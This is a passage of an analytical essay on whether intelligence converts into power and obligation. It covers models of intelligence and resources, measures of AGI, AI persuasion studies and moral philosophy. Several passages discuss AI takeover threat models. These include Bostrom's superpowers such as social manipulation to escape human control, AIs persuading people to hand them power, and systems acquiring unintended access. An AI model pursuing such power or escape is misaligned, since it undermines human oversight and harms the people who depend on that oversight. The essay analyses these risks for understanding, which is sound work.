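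Adding the inputs makes sense when they are alternative ways to the same end. A visitor can get through a locked door with a key, a crowbar or the porter's help, and needs only one of them. Multiplying makes sense when every input is necessary. Amodei's air force is more constrained than multiplying implies, since an eleventh pilot adds almost nothing when there are only ten single-seat planes. Most large projects mix alternatives and necessities. A builder may have several ways to get a crane but can't build a tower without one. People who expect intelligence to bring power tend to think of the alternative ways to get what a project needs, while their critics tend to think of the things it can't do without.

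The multiplying model is less reassuring than its last row makes it seem, because an AI system that nobody can consult has no power but is also useless to its owners, who will therefore give it some access. The first small amount of access matters most. With 1 per cent of ordinary resources, the agent with a thousand times the intelligence goes from no power to slightly more than an ordinary agent has.

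The exact numbers mean little, because it isn't clear what "ten times the intelligence" would be. An IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70 in any useful sense. If we replaced every intelligence score with its square root, the exponent would have to change from 0.3 to 0.6 to describe the same facts. The exponent is also unrelated to the correlation of 0.3 between ability and power assumed earlier for people.

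The model also treats each agent as if it were alone. Morriss coined the term "vehicle fallacy" for the mistake of reducing power to the resources that give people power. Dowding replies that this is not a mistake if we measure resources relative to what others have, because the power of money depends on how it is distributed. If everyone at an auction has ten times as much money, the same person will probably win. Intelligence works the same way in any contest. Grace notes that an advanced AI system should be compared with a human who has the best available tools, including other AI. Power over nature is different, because a better vaccine works just as well if everybody has it.

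### Can intelligence acquire the rest?

The main reply is that an intelligent agent can obtain what it lacks by earning money, winning trust, hiring people and building machines. Thales did something like this when he cornered the market in olive presses, though he needed money for the deposits. If the reply is right, the other inputs matter at the start, but intelligence determines the outcome.

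Grace distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will tend to have an even larger share of control later. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent than David, she will have the larger share later even if David has more control now. The reply depends on the second claim, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe it.

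The multiplying model can show what the claim would require. Suppose Charlotte is ten times as intelligent as David and equally socially skilled, but he has 100 units of resources to her one. He starts with about three times her power. If each agent's yearly gain in units of resources equals its power, Charlotte overtakes David in power after a little under five years and in resources after about 25.

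In the long run, her advantage in this model approaches a factor of 3.2, compared with the factor of two that her intelligence would give her if their resources were equal. If both could acquire social skill in the same way, her advantage would approach a factor of ten, in proportion to her intelligence. A single-axis account of power would then be nearly right in the long run.

But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If we replace "a year" with "a month", Charlotte overtakes David in power within five months. Growth may instead favour those who already have a lot. The LessWrong essay suggests that power usually grows roughly in proportion to its current size. If David's resources grew by 5 per cent a year and Charlotte's by 10 per cent, she would need about 99 years to match him. If large holdings grew at a sufficiently higher rate than small ones, she would never catch up.

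David also does nothing to stop Charlotte in this model. A real David could change his locks, refuse to trade with her or ask the government to intervene. Dionysius intervened in this way when he expelled the man who had cornered the iron. Charlotte might then do best to make herself so useful that David prefers to give her access. Grace imagines AI systems that are kept from power mainly by general suspicion but speak so persuasively that people may willingly give them power.

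More intelligent people seem to gain other sources of power slowly. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Over a forty-year career, that is $240,000 to $740,000 before tax and interest, enough to buy a house in many places but not much influence over a government. This is weak evidence about AI, because humans can't work all night for years or make a thousand copies of themselves.

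Researchers could test this more directly by giving AI systems of differing capability the same small sum of money, accounts and deadline, and recording what each controls at the end. They could repeat the test with one system and several starting sums. If capable systems with little money regularly overtook weaker systems with a lot, that would support the reply, and the time they took would be a first estimate of the speed. A simulated market would be safer than a real one, but it would leave out most of the people whose trust a system has to win.

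Companies' own records would help to fill that gap. They could show how long a firm waits before it lets a reliable system spend money without approval, how often systems obtain access that nobody meant to give them, and how quickly people notice and revoke that access. The speed of revocation matters because a system that keeps a permission for a year acquires far more power than one that loses it the same afternoon.

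## How should the threshold of advanced AI be set if abilities are uneven?

Bostrom's imaginary machine with an IQ of 6,455 might be good at nothing except test questions. Some researchers have tried to design measures that suit machines as well as people. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Bostrom grants that these could be useful for science, but he doubted they would help him much. He still could not tell from a superhuman score whether the machine could "achieve practically important outcomes in the world".

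The threshold of advanced AI is the point at which people class a system as general, transformative or superhuman. Forecasters predict when AI will reach it, and companies promise to take extra precautions before they get there. If ability were a single quantity, setting the threshold would only require choosing a number. Because abilities are uneven, someone also has to decide which ones count and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

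Bostrom's solution was to list the abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation matters because it could win an AI supporters or help it escape human control. Bostrom calls one of these abilities a "superpower" only when it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined, so his threshold rises as everyone else improves. He also expects AIs to differ greatly in their abilities, and thinks a system with one strong ability might use it to get others. For example, a system that is excellent at AI research but has no social skill could try to build some.

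### One index

The simplest kind of threshold is a value on an index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is then

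1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27 per cent, one at 140 should score 50 per cent, and one at 150 should score 73 per cent. With a slope of 0.3, they should score 5, 50 and 95 per cent. A computer finds the capabilities (*C*), difficulties (*D*) and slopes (*a*) that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models took both tests.

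Epoch AI's scale has no natural units. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and warns that a value means nothing by itself. Calling a system advanced at 170 would be arbitrary unless someone could say what systems at 170 can do. The benchmarks that contribute most to the scale cover science, mathematics, coding and computer use. A model with fewer than four benchmark results gets no value. A model that is brilliant at only one thing may get a low value, a problem Epoch AI partly addresses with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security.

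The choice of index can also affect the answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, used Epoch AI's index and then repeated its tests on two other scales. All three main hypotheses held on a scale based on people's preferences between models, but one failed on another index built from benchmarks.

### A cognitive profile

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that places *g* above a set of broad abilities and many narrow ones. From it they take ten domains and test each with tasks adapted from those psychologists give to people. Every domain is worth 10 per cent, and 100 per cent means AGI. They scored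 two of OpenAI's models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

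The most striking result is that both models scored zero on memory storage, meaning neither could keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around such gaps, for example by having a model hold a whole software project in its working memory. This requires a lot of computation and fails when a task takes weeks. They warn that workarounds can make a system look more general than it is. That is a fair warning about the system's mind, but someone worried about its power should probably test it with the workarounds, since that is how people will use it.

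*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten domains come from a theory with sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six, including touch, smell and skilled movement. They did this deliberately, to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Social skill has no domain of its own either. Empathy comes under general knowledge, reading facial expressions under visual processing, and working out what others think under reasoning. A system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to persuade anyone.

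The total is insensitive to such choices. Suppose we added a domain for persuasion, in which GPT-5 got full marks, and one for physical skill, in which it got none. With twelve equal weights, its total would fall only from 57 to 56 per cent, even though both results would be important to anyone who cares about power. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total.

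*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't state whether a system must act on its own initiative or only perform well when prompted. An assistant that answers every question perfectly but never starts anything itself might qualify as AGI, though it would be much less worrying than a system with the same abilities and plans of its own.

### Levels, separate scales, power and money

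*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults. A general system must reach the given level on most cognitive tasks. This is easier to satisfy than a requirement for every domain, but it can hide a serious weakness. The definition again mostly leaves out physical tasks.

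The AI Capability Indicators (2025) from the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, are broader. They use nine separate scales of five levels each. These include scales for social interaction, manipulating objects and robots, so a system can be high on language and low on all three. The OECD's scales come closest to a full capability profile, but someone still has to choose which levels make a system advanced.

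In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts a system's capability as advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, business and political strategy, and persuasion. The system need not be good at everything, so one that could not draw or remember the previous week might still qualify if it could design weapons or win elections.

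OpenAI's 2018 charter sets the threshold by economic output, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition weights social and physical abilities by how much people pay for them, so it includes plumbing but mostly leaves out comforting a friend. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports of a cruder test, under which OpenAI and Microsoft would count an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn that much without being intelligent.

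### When one profile exceeds another

Suppose two systems have scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, coding and dealing with people.

| System | Mathematics | Coding | People | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| All-rounder | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The ordinary average puts the specialist and the all-rounder level. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) penalises unevenness, so it puts the all-rounder well ahead. The minimum puts the all-rounder even further ahead, while the maximum favours the specialist. No calculation can show which of these rules is correct, because they measure different things.

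We don't need to choose a rule when one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, because it has the higher profile however we weight the abilities. This method gives a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. A system with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 clearly exceeds the all-rounder, but neither of them clearly exceeds the specialist.

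As the list of abilities grows, it becomes more common for neither of two systems to exceed the other on all of them. If abilities were independent, the chance that one of two random systems exceeded the other on all *n* abilities would be 2^(1−*n*), which is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. If abilities were perfectly correlated, one system would always exceed the other on all of them, and a single scale would lose no information.

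GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no average is needed to show that it is more capable. Comparing it with people is harder. A well-educated adult seems clearly ahead of GPT-5 on their scale, but this is partly because each domain is capped at 10 points, so GPT-5 gets no credit for being better at mathematics than such an adult. If the cap were higher, it would probably be impossible to rank the two without weighing domains against each other, because GPT-5 would be ahead in some and the adult far ahead in memory.

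Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system must have no crippling weakness, so an ordinary average overstates how general an uneven system is. He recalculated earlier scores with a family of means that runs from the ordinary average towards the lowest score. GPT-5's earlier total of 58 per cent fell to 16 per cent with the geometric mean and to practically zero with the stricter harmonic mean. His preferred measure averages over the whole range between the ordinary and harmonic means, and gives GPT-5 24 per cent and GPT-4 7 per cent.

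These numbers are less solid than they look. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's 16 per cent depends almost entirely on the size of that number. If he had treated a zero as 1 per cent, the score would have been about 39 per cent. He finds it encouraging that his 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult set of reasoning puzzles, which were 10 and 18 per cent in different versions, but the two percentages measure different things and there is no reason they should agree.

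In his more useful calculation, a successor's memory storage improves from 0 to 30 per cent while nothing else changes. On Hendrycks and colleagues' figures, the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 54. Anyone watching the average could easily miss the change, yet a system that remembered even some of what happened last week could do jobs that were previously impossible for it.

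### What the systems of 2026 can do with people

The systems of late 2026 are very strong at mathematics and science. A year earlier, GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on a scale whose top level is a well-educated adult, and the best models now appear to outscore human specialists on tests of scientific knowledge. Some of those tests reward wide recall more than the ability to do research. Still, the best systems already score close to the maximum that a threshold based only on written examinations could require.

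Social skill is harder to test, but there is now good evidence about one part of it, persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

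Some of the human persuaders had come through a tournament that started with 1,154 members of the public. Others were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
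|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, which was more than before, though the improvement could have been chance. The AI still shifted opinions by about 4 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

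Much of the AI's lead over the coached debaters came from volume, so it may not all reflect social skill. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. But even the slowed-down AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, and nobody outside an experiment has to slow it down.

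The effects had also faded when the researchers followed up, typically ten months later. The AI's shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' shift was too small to detect. Everyone in the study was talking to a stranger by text, and a friend or long-trusted leader might do better than any debater. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test politicians, salespeople or negotiators, and a £1 bonus matters much less to people than a vote or their life's savings.

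Persuasion is also only one part of social skill. In 2025 Anthropic tested a broader range of skills in Project Vend, an experiment in which its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom worked there. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts and it sold some goods for less than they cost. A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, did better commercially, but people could still talk the system into bad deals. These results are old by the standards of the field, so newer models may be much better.

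Even so, the two kinds of result show why "social skill" may be too coarse for a threshold. Persuading a stranger over fifteen minutes and resisting persuasion for a month are both social tasks, but a system could be excellent at the first and bad at the second. A company choosing a system to run a shop should worry about gullibility, while an election official should worry more about persuasion.

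Claude also needed people to stock the shelves. Success at messaging or mathematics is no evidence that a system could do this work with a robot, so physical capacity needs its own tests, such as unpacking a delivery in an unfamiliar room. The tests should also cover other machines, because an AI connected to cranes, drones or laboratory equipment has considerable physical capacity even if no robot can yet fold a shirt as well as a person can.

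### Do abilities rise together?

The best defence of a single index is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so uneven abilities matter less than they seem to. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds as between benchmarks of the same kind. If this holds for every ability that matters, an index would save a lot of testing.

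If scores follow bell curves, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 would rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders nearly a quarter of the time. Knowing a model's score on one benchmark would also leave a wide range of likely scores on the other, about two-thirds as wide as if we didn't know the first score. A correlation that is good enough for describing a hundred models is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether one particular model is safe to release.

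The correlation may also come largely from progress over time. New models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so any sample that includes both will show strong correlations. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Abilities could be much more uneven among models released within the same few months.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor in the benchmark scores of language models, much as Spearman did with school grades. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the differences, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for human test scores. When he divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began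 to train models specially for reasoning.

This suggests that abilities are becoming less correlated, which would be important, but the finding isn't secure because the last group contained only four models. With so few, the largest factor must account for at least a third of the differences even if the scores are random. Krakauer says that the data can't confirm a second factor. Other studies also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one that found a single general factor in language models with another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

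Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but Epoch AI found a little evidence for the second. A general factor accounted for about half the differences in scores, and the next largest pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were better at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic was known to be working on.

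The answer matters a great deal for abilities that the benchmarks omit. In the deep world, a rising index would be a warning that persuasion and robot control were improving too. In the contingent world, they would improve only if someone worked on them, and a malicious or careless developer could push one dangerous ability far ahead of the others. To find out which world we are in, researchers would need to test the same models on persuasion, negotiation and physical tasks, not just on more mathematics and coding, and see whether the index predicted the results among models of the same age.

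Most adults find certain visual puzzles easy but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. No single scale can rank the two groups correctly on both tests. An index may therefore work well for comparing models with each other but badly for identifying when they surpass people.

### Different thresholds for different purposes

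A single index is the best way to follow progress over several years. It smooths out the quirks of individual tests and keeps working when models reach full marks on the old ones. A sudden change in its slope would be worth investigating. But the index is a poor trigger for precautions, because a system can become dangerous in one respect while its index rises at the usual rate.

To count as generally capable, or as able to take over a person's job, a system must meet a minimum level in every ability involved. A care assistant who can't lift a patient can't do the whole job, however good they are at paperwork. For a job done entirely by text, the scales for physical abilities don't matter. But it is hard to justify leaving physical and social abilities out of a threshold for "general" capability without qualification, so a score of 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure might be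 better described as general cognitive ability.

If the threshold is meant to warn of danger, a single ability should be enough to meet it. Carlsmith's definition works this way, and Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, including one that could create a pandemic and one that could attack power grids. The models that beat the debaters included some from about GPT-5's generation, which scored just over 50 per cent on the scale of progress towards AGI. Anyone who waited for a score of 100 per cent before considering persuasion would have been too late. An AI that lacks an ability may also still be dangerous, because a human accomplice can supply it.

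This rule can flag harmless systems. Suppose evaluators test for ten dangerous abilities, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, a harmless system has about a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one. Evaluators can reduce this by repeating any test that sets off an alarm. They should also keep the list short, since some superhuman abilities, such as a pocket calculator's arithmetic, pose no threat.

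Economic output is a reasonable threshold for someone planning taxes or pensions, who needs to know what work machines are actually doing. But it comes too late as a warning, because output also depends on prices, laws and firms' willingness to change. A system could have the necessary abilities for years before they showed up in the figures, and a stolen or secret system might never show up in them.

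None of these thresholds measures power directly, because each only partly accounts for what other people allow a system to do. In the discussion below the summary of Bostrom's chapter, one reader worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it well enough to gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant, and that anyone who wanted to buy shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. Whether the first reader's fear is justified depends on how quickly people would notice the AI's growing dominance.

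## Do greater abilities bring greater obligations?

A trader powerful enough to make governments close the stock markets could also pay for a lot of famine relief. According to step 2 of the single-axis argument, such an agent ought to do more than other people because it has more power. Most people would accept something like this about billionaires and rich countries. But concluding that an agent ought to help because it can requires a moral principle, and the principles philosophers have proposed depend on different abilities.

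### What "ought implies can" leaves open

Philosophers use the slogan "ought implies can", which they usually credit to Immanuel Kant, for the idea that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. A man who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though he may have a duty to shout for help.

Being able to do something doesn't by itself create a duty to do it, although being unable to do it can cancel one. Most people could learn to recite the alphabet backwards, for example, but hardly anyone has a duty to.

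The relevant sense of "can" is Morriss's ableness, which depends on circumstances as well as skill. Nobody would say that a champion swimmer in chains ought to swim to a drowning child. If someone unlocks the chains, the swimmer gains that duty without becoming any better at swimming.

Inability doesn't always excuse people, though. A lifeguard who gets drunk before his shift can't save a child who falls in. Some philosophers would say he ought to save the child all the same. Others would say his duty was to stay sober, and he had already broken it when the child fell in. Without some duty to stay capable, people could escape their obligations by making themselves weak or ignorant.

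A person who can do more has fewer excuses and more possible duties, but we need a criterion besides ability to determine which of those are actual duties.

### The pond

The best-known proposal is in Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Singer argues that people ought to prevent bad things when they can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a child's death.

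Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each, and donors had so far given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the unrecoverable costs of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had passed £275 million.

Singer thinks that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help makes a moral difference in itself. He accepts that distance may once have mattered in practice, because people could do more for the poor of their own town than for famine victims in India. Fast travel and communication changed that. His principle implies that people in rich countries then acquired new duties, though their brains were no better than their great-grandparents'. Saving the child in the pond or helping famine victims takes little more intelligence than noticing the child or reading a newspaper.

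The principle does support step 2. Suppose anyone left with less than £10,000 a year would suffer as badly as the people they were helping. Someone with £30,000 would then owe £20,000, and someone with £1 million would owe £990,000, which is a larger share as well as a larger sum. Singer also offers a milder version that requires people to help only when they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. He says even this version requires them to give away the money they spend on clothes they don't need.

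Singer accepts that, in the world as it is, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. Many readers would reject his principle for that reason, but he sees no reason why it should count against the principle rather than against our ordinary standards. His example of a child drowning in a pond doesn't settle the disagreement, because a narrower duty to rescue people in immediate danger nearby would explain equally well why we should save the child. But that narrower duty also falls on whoever is in a position to help, so a highly intelligent bystander has no greater duty to save the child than anyone else who can wade in.

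### Who should put it right?

The capacity principle is one way to decide which of several agents should help. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) discusses the political philosopher David Miller's statement of it, which assigns duties to remedy a bad situation according to each agent's capacity to discharge them. Miller complained that "capacity" blends how effective an agent would be with how burdensome helping would be for that agent. The strongest swimmer on a beach may find a rescue very distressing, or hate the attention that follows. If someone slightly weaker could do it with much less burden, Miller doubted that the duty should fall on the strongest.

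Ballivian replies that capacity consists only of ability and opportunity, so fear matters only if it makes the rescue less likely to succeed. Suppose A is wearing work clothes and B a swimsuit, and they are equally able to save the child. The rescue would ruin A's clothes, but Ballivian thinks the two have equal capacities and equally strong duties. That seems right, but ruined clothes matter very little compared with a life. If A would lose an arm, B should go instead. Ballivian may be right about the word "capacity", but large losses to the rescuer must affect the duty somehow.

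Ballivian counts cognitive ability as one kind of capacity, alongside physical, financial and technical ability. Intelligence therefore matters when the task calls for it. If a passenger falls ill on a plane, a doctor on board has the strongest duty to help because of her medical knowledge, even if a mathematician in the next row is more intelligent.

According to Dzah's thesis, which examines Miller's theory, Miller lists six factors, and only one of them, the capacity to help, is an ability. The other five are that the agent caused the harm, is to blame for it, is responsible for it as an outcome of its own actions, has benefited, and belongs to the same community as the victims.

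In a lecture on climate change, Miller (2009) gives examples in which ability hardly matters. A man who knows that his grandfather stole a valuable picture ought to return it to the owner's heir. A polluter who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful, and later learns that it has done lasting damage, owes a clean-up or compensation. Miller allows exceptions, for instance if the causal link was very indirect or the process brought large benefits to the wider community. But the polluter's intelligence doesn't change what he owes, and a brilliant neighbour who polluted nothing doesn't share the obligation.

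Capacity matters again when the polluter is bankrupt. He can't pay, so if "ought" implies "can", he has no duty to pay for now, and the river is still dirty. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, suggests that when dividing the costs of a state's duties according to wrongdoing leaves some costs uncovered, the rest might be assigned on other grounds, such as benefit, association or capacity.

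Plato wanted the wisest to rule, but in the *Republic*, Socrates argues that philosophers must leave their studies and govern because the city educated them for that purpose, not only because they are wise. Philosophers in other cities, who educated themselves, have no such obligation. His argument depends on who benefited, one of Miller's six factors.

### Power over someone else's fate

Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, argues that power can create a duty without any contract, real or imagined, whereas many theories of justice trace duties to cooperation that benefits everyone. He finds the idea in the *Sutta-Nipata*, where the Buddha argues that humans have responsibilities to other animals because humans are so much more powerful. Likewise, a mother has a reason to help her child because she can do things for it that it can't do for itself. The argument doesn't depend on her having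 given birth to it or hoping it will repay her.

Sen claims only that if a person is free to take an action and judges that it would make the world more just, she ought to consider seriously whether to take it. He does not say she must act, because many actions could meet both conditions and she may not be able to do them all. This is much weaker than Singer's principle. A defender of step 2 who relies on Sen can show that powerful agents have more actions to consider, but not yet that they are obliged to do more.

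Intelligence plays a small part in the second condition, since a more intelligent person will more often see that an action would help. But if the duty applied only to people who noticed an injustice, anyone could avoid it by not looking. Sen's argument therefore needs some duty to find out what one's power could do.

In *Why justice?*, Rasmussen objects that duties based on power are unsuited to a legal order. A bargain between a rich man and a poor man succeeds only if both agree to it. But when the rich man acts on a duty that comes from his power, his success depends on whether he follows the right rule or reaches the right result, and the poor man's agreement may not matter. Rasmussen's objection is to building law on such duties, so there could still be a moral duty to help. The objection is also a useful warning about helpers who are far more intelligent than the people they help,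 because they may be confident that they know best.

In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, Goodin (1985) argues that our special duties to families, friends and clients come from the other person's vulnerability, rather than from the commitments we have made, as people usually suppose. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, he holds that agents acquire special responsibilities to the extent that others are vulnerable to their choices or depend on them. Many more people are vulnerable to us than we have made promises to, so Goodin concludes that our duties reach further than we usually admit. He defends the welfare state as one good way of meeting some of them.

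This makes the relationship more important than anyone's general ability. A baby depends more on its teenage babysitter than on the Nobel laureate next door, so the babysitter owes it more that evening. If the babysitter faints and the laureate hears the baby crying, he also acquires a duty to the baby, as any neighbour would.

However, a difference in intelligence can itself make one person vulnerable to another. A client who can't follow a contract has to trust his lawyer. The wider the gap in understanding, the fewer of her mistakes and lies he can detect, and the more care and honesty she owes him. Of all these arguments, Goodin's comes closest to linking obligation with intelligence. But the duty depends on the gap between two people and on one relying on the other, so the lawyer has no such duty to a stranger who never consults her.

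### Foresight, moral understanding and options

Perhaps intelligence adds duties of its own, by letting an agent foresee more consequences, understand moral reasons better or find more ways to act.

Suppose an engineer crossing a busy bridge sees a crack and realises that the bridge is about to collapse. The other people on it notice nothing unusual. She ought to raise the alarm. Whether the others ought to raise it too is disputed, for the same reason as in the case of the swimmer who mistook a child's shouts for play. If duties depend on evidence, her foresight gives her a duty that the others lack. If duties depend on the facts, everyone on the bridge has the same duty, and her foresight means only that she can't plead ignorance as the others can.

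The answer is clearer for duties to repair harm, which don't depend on foresight. Miller holds that an agent deserves blame only if it knew, or should have known, that its action was harmful. He estimates that the risk of global warming was common knowledge by about 1985, and concludes that nations aren't to blame for what they emitted before then. But a polluter who couldn't have known that he was damaging a river still has to repair the damage.

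Intelligence also affects what a person should have known. If one person can discover a danger in ten minutes and another would need a month, we can reasonably expect more of the first. Foresight can also remove duties. If the engineer sees that the bridge will fall before she could get back across it, she has no duty to return for someone on the far side.

Better moral understanding, like the recluse's, seems to affect how much blame a person deserves more than what duties she has, since cruelty is wrong however well a person understands morality. Someone who joins an ethics committee takes on a duty to judge hard cases well, but that duty comes from accepting the post, even if she was chosen for her understanding.

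It is also uncertain how far intelligence brings moral understanding. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research going back to 1941, criticises many studies for how they selected participants and measured intelligence. It uses the term "mindware" for learned rules and habits of thought, including moral ones. People can lack some of these or have faulty ones, often without noticing.

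The review illustrates missing mindware with a test for a disease that two people in 10,000 have. The test detects 99 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Most people say that a patient who tests positive is very likely to have the disease. But testing 10,000 people would produce about two true positives and 500 false ones, so the patient's chance of having it is about one in 250. (The review gives one in 500, apparently by mistake.) A clever person can easily get this wrong if they have never learned to ask how common a disease is, and they may make moral mistakes for the same kind of reason.

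The ability to find more options seems the most likely to increase an agent's obligations. Suppose two children are drowning in a river and most people on the bank could save only one. A woman who realises that a fallen branch would reach both children ought to save both. Her idea may also make the rescue easier or safer, so that she can't excuse herself by saying it is too difficult or dangerous.

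But the branch was available to everyone on the bank. In one sense, anybody can open a safe, because anybody can turn the dial to the right numbers. If "can" has this sense, the others on the bank also ought to have saved both children, though they aren't to blame for failing to. If "can" requires knowing how, the woman has a duty that they lack. The difference between these senses matters less for real skills. An untrained person couldn't perform heart surgery even by luck, so only a surgeon can have a duty to perform it.

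Someone with a boat could also have saved both children. Money, tools, friends and strength give an agent options, as thought does, so an agent with more options may owe more without being more intelligent.

### Equal above a minimum

Another view is that everyone above some minimum has the same duties. It draws on what the philosopher John Rawls called a range property in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Being inside a circle is a range property because every point inside is equally inside, whether near the centre or the edge. Rawls thought people were equal in the same way if they had at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good.

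Rawls was explaining why people have an equal claim to justice, but the idea also applies to some of their duties. A professor and a forklift driver have the same duty not to kill, steal or cheat, and being clever doesn't make a promise more binding.

The idea of equal duties seems to fit duties to help less well, since a surgeon can owe a dying patient help that a clerk can't. A defender of equal duties can reply that the same rule applies to both, to help when they can at reasonable cost, and that the surgeon's circumstances require her to act on it more often. This removes much of the disagreement, because people's duties can be equal in the sense that the same rules apply to everyone, even if those rules give some people more to do.

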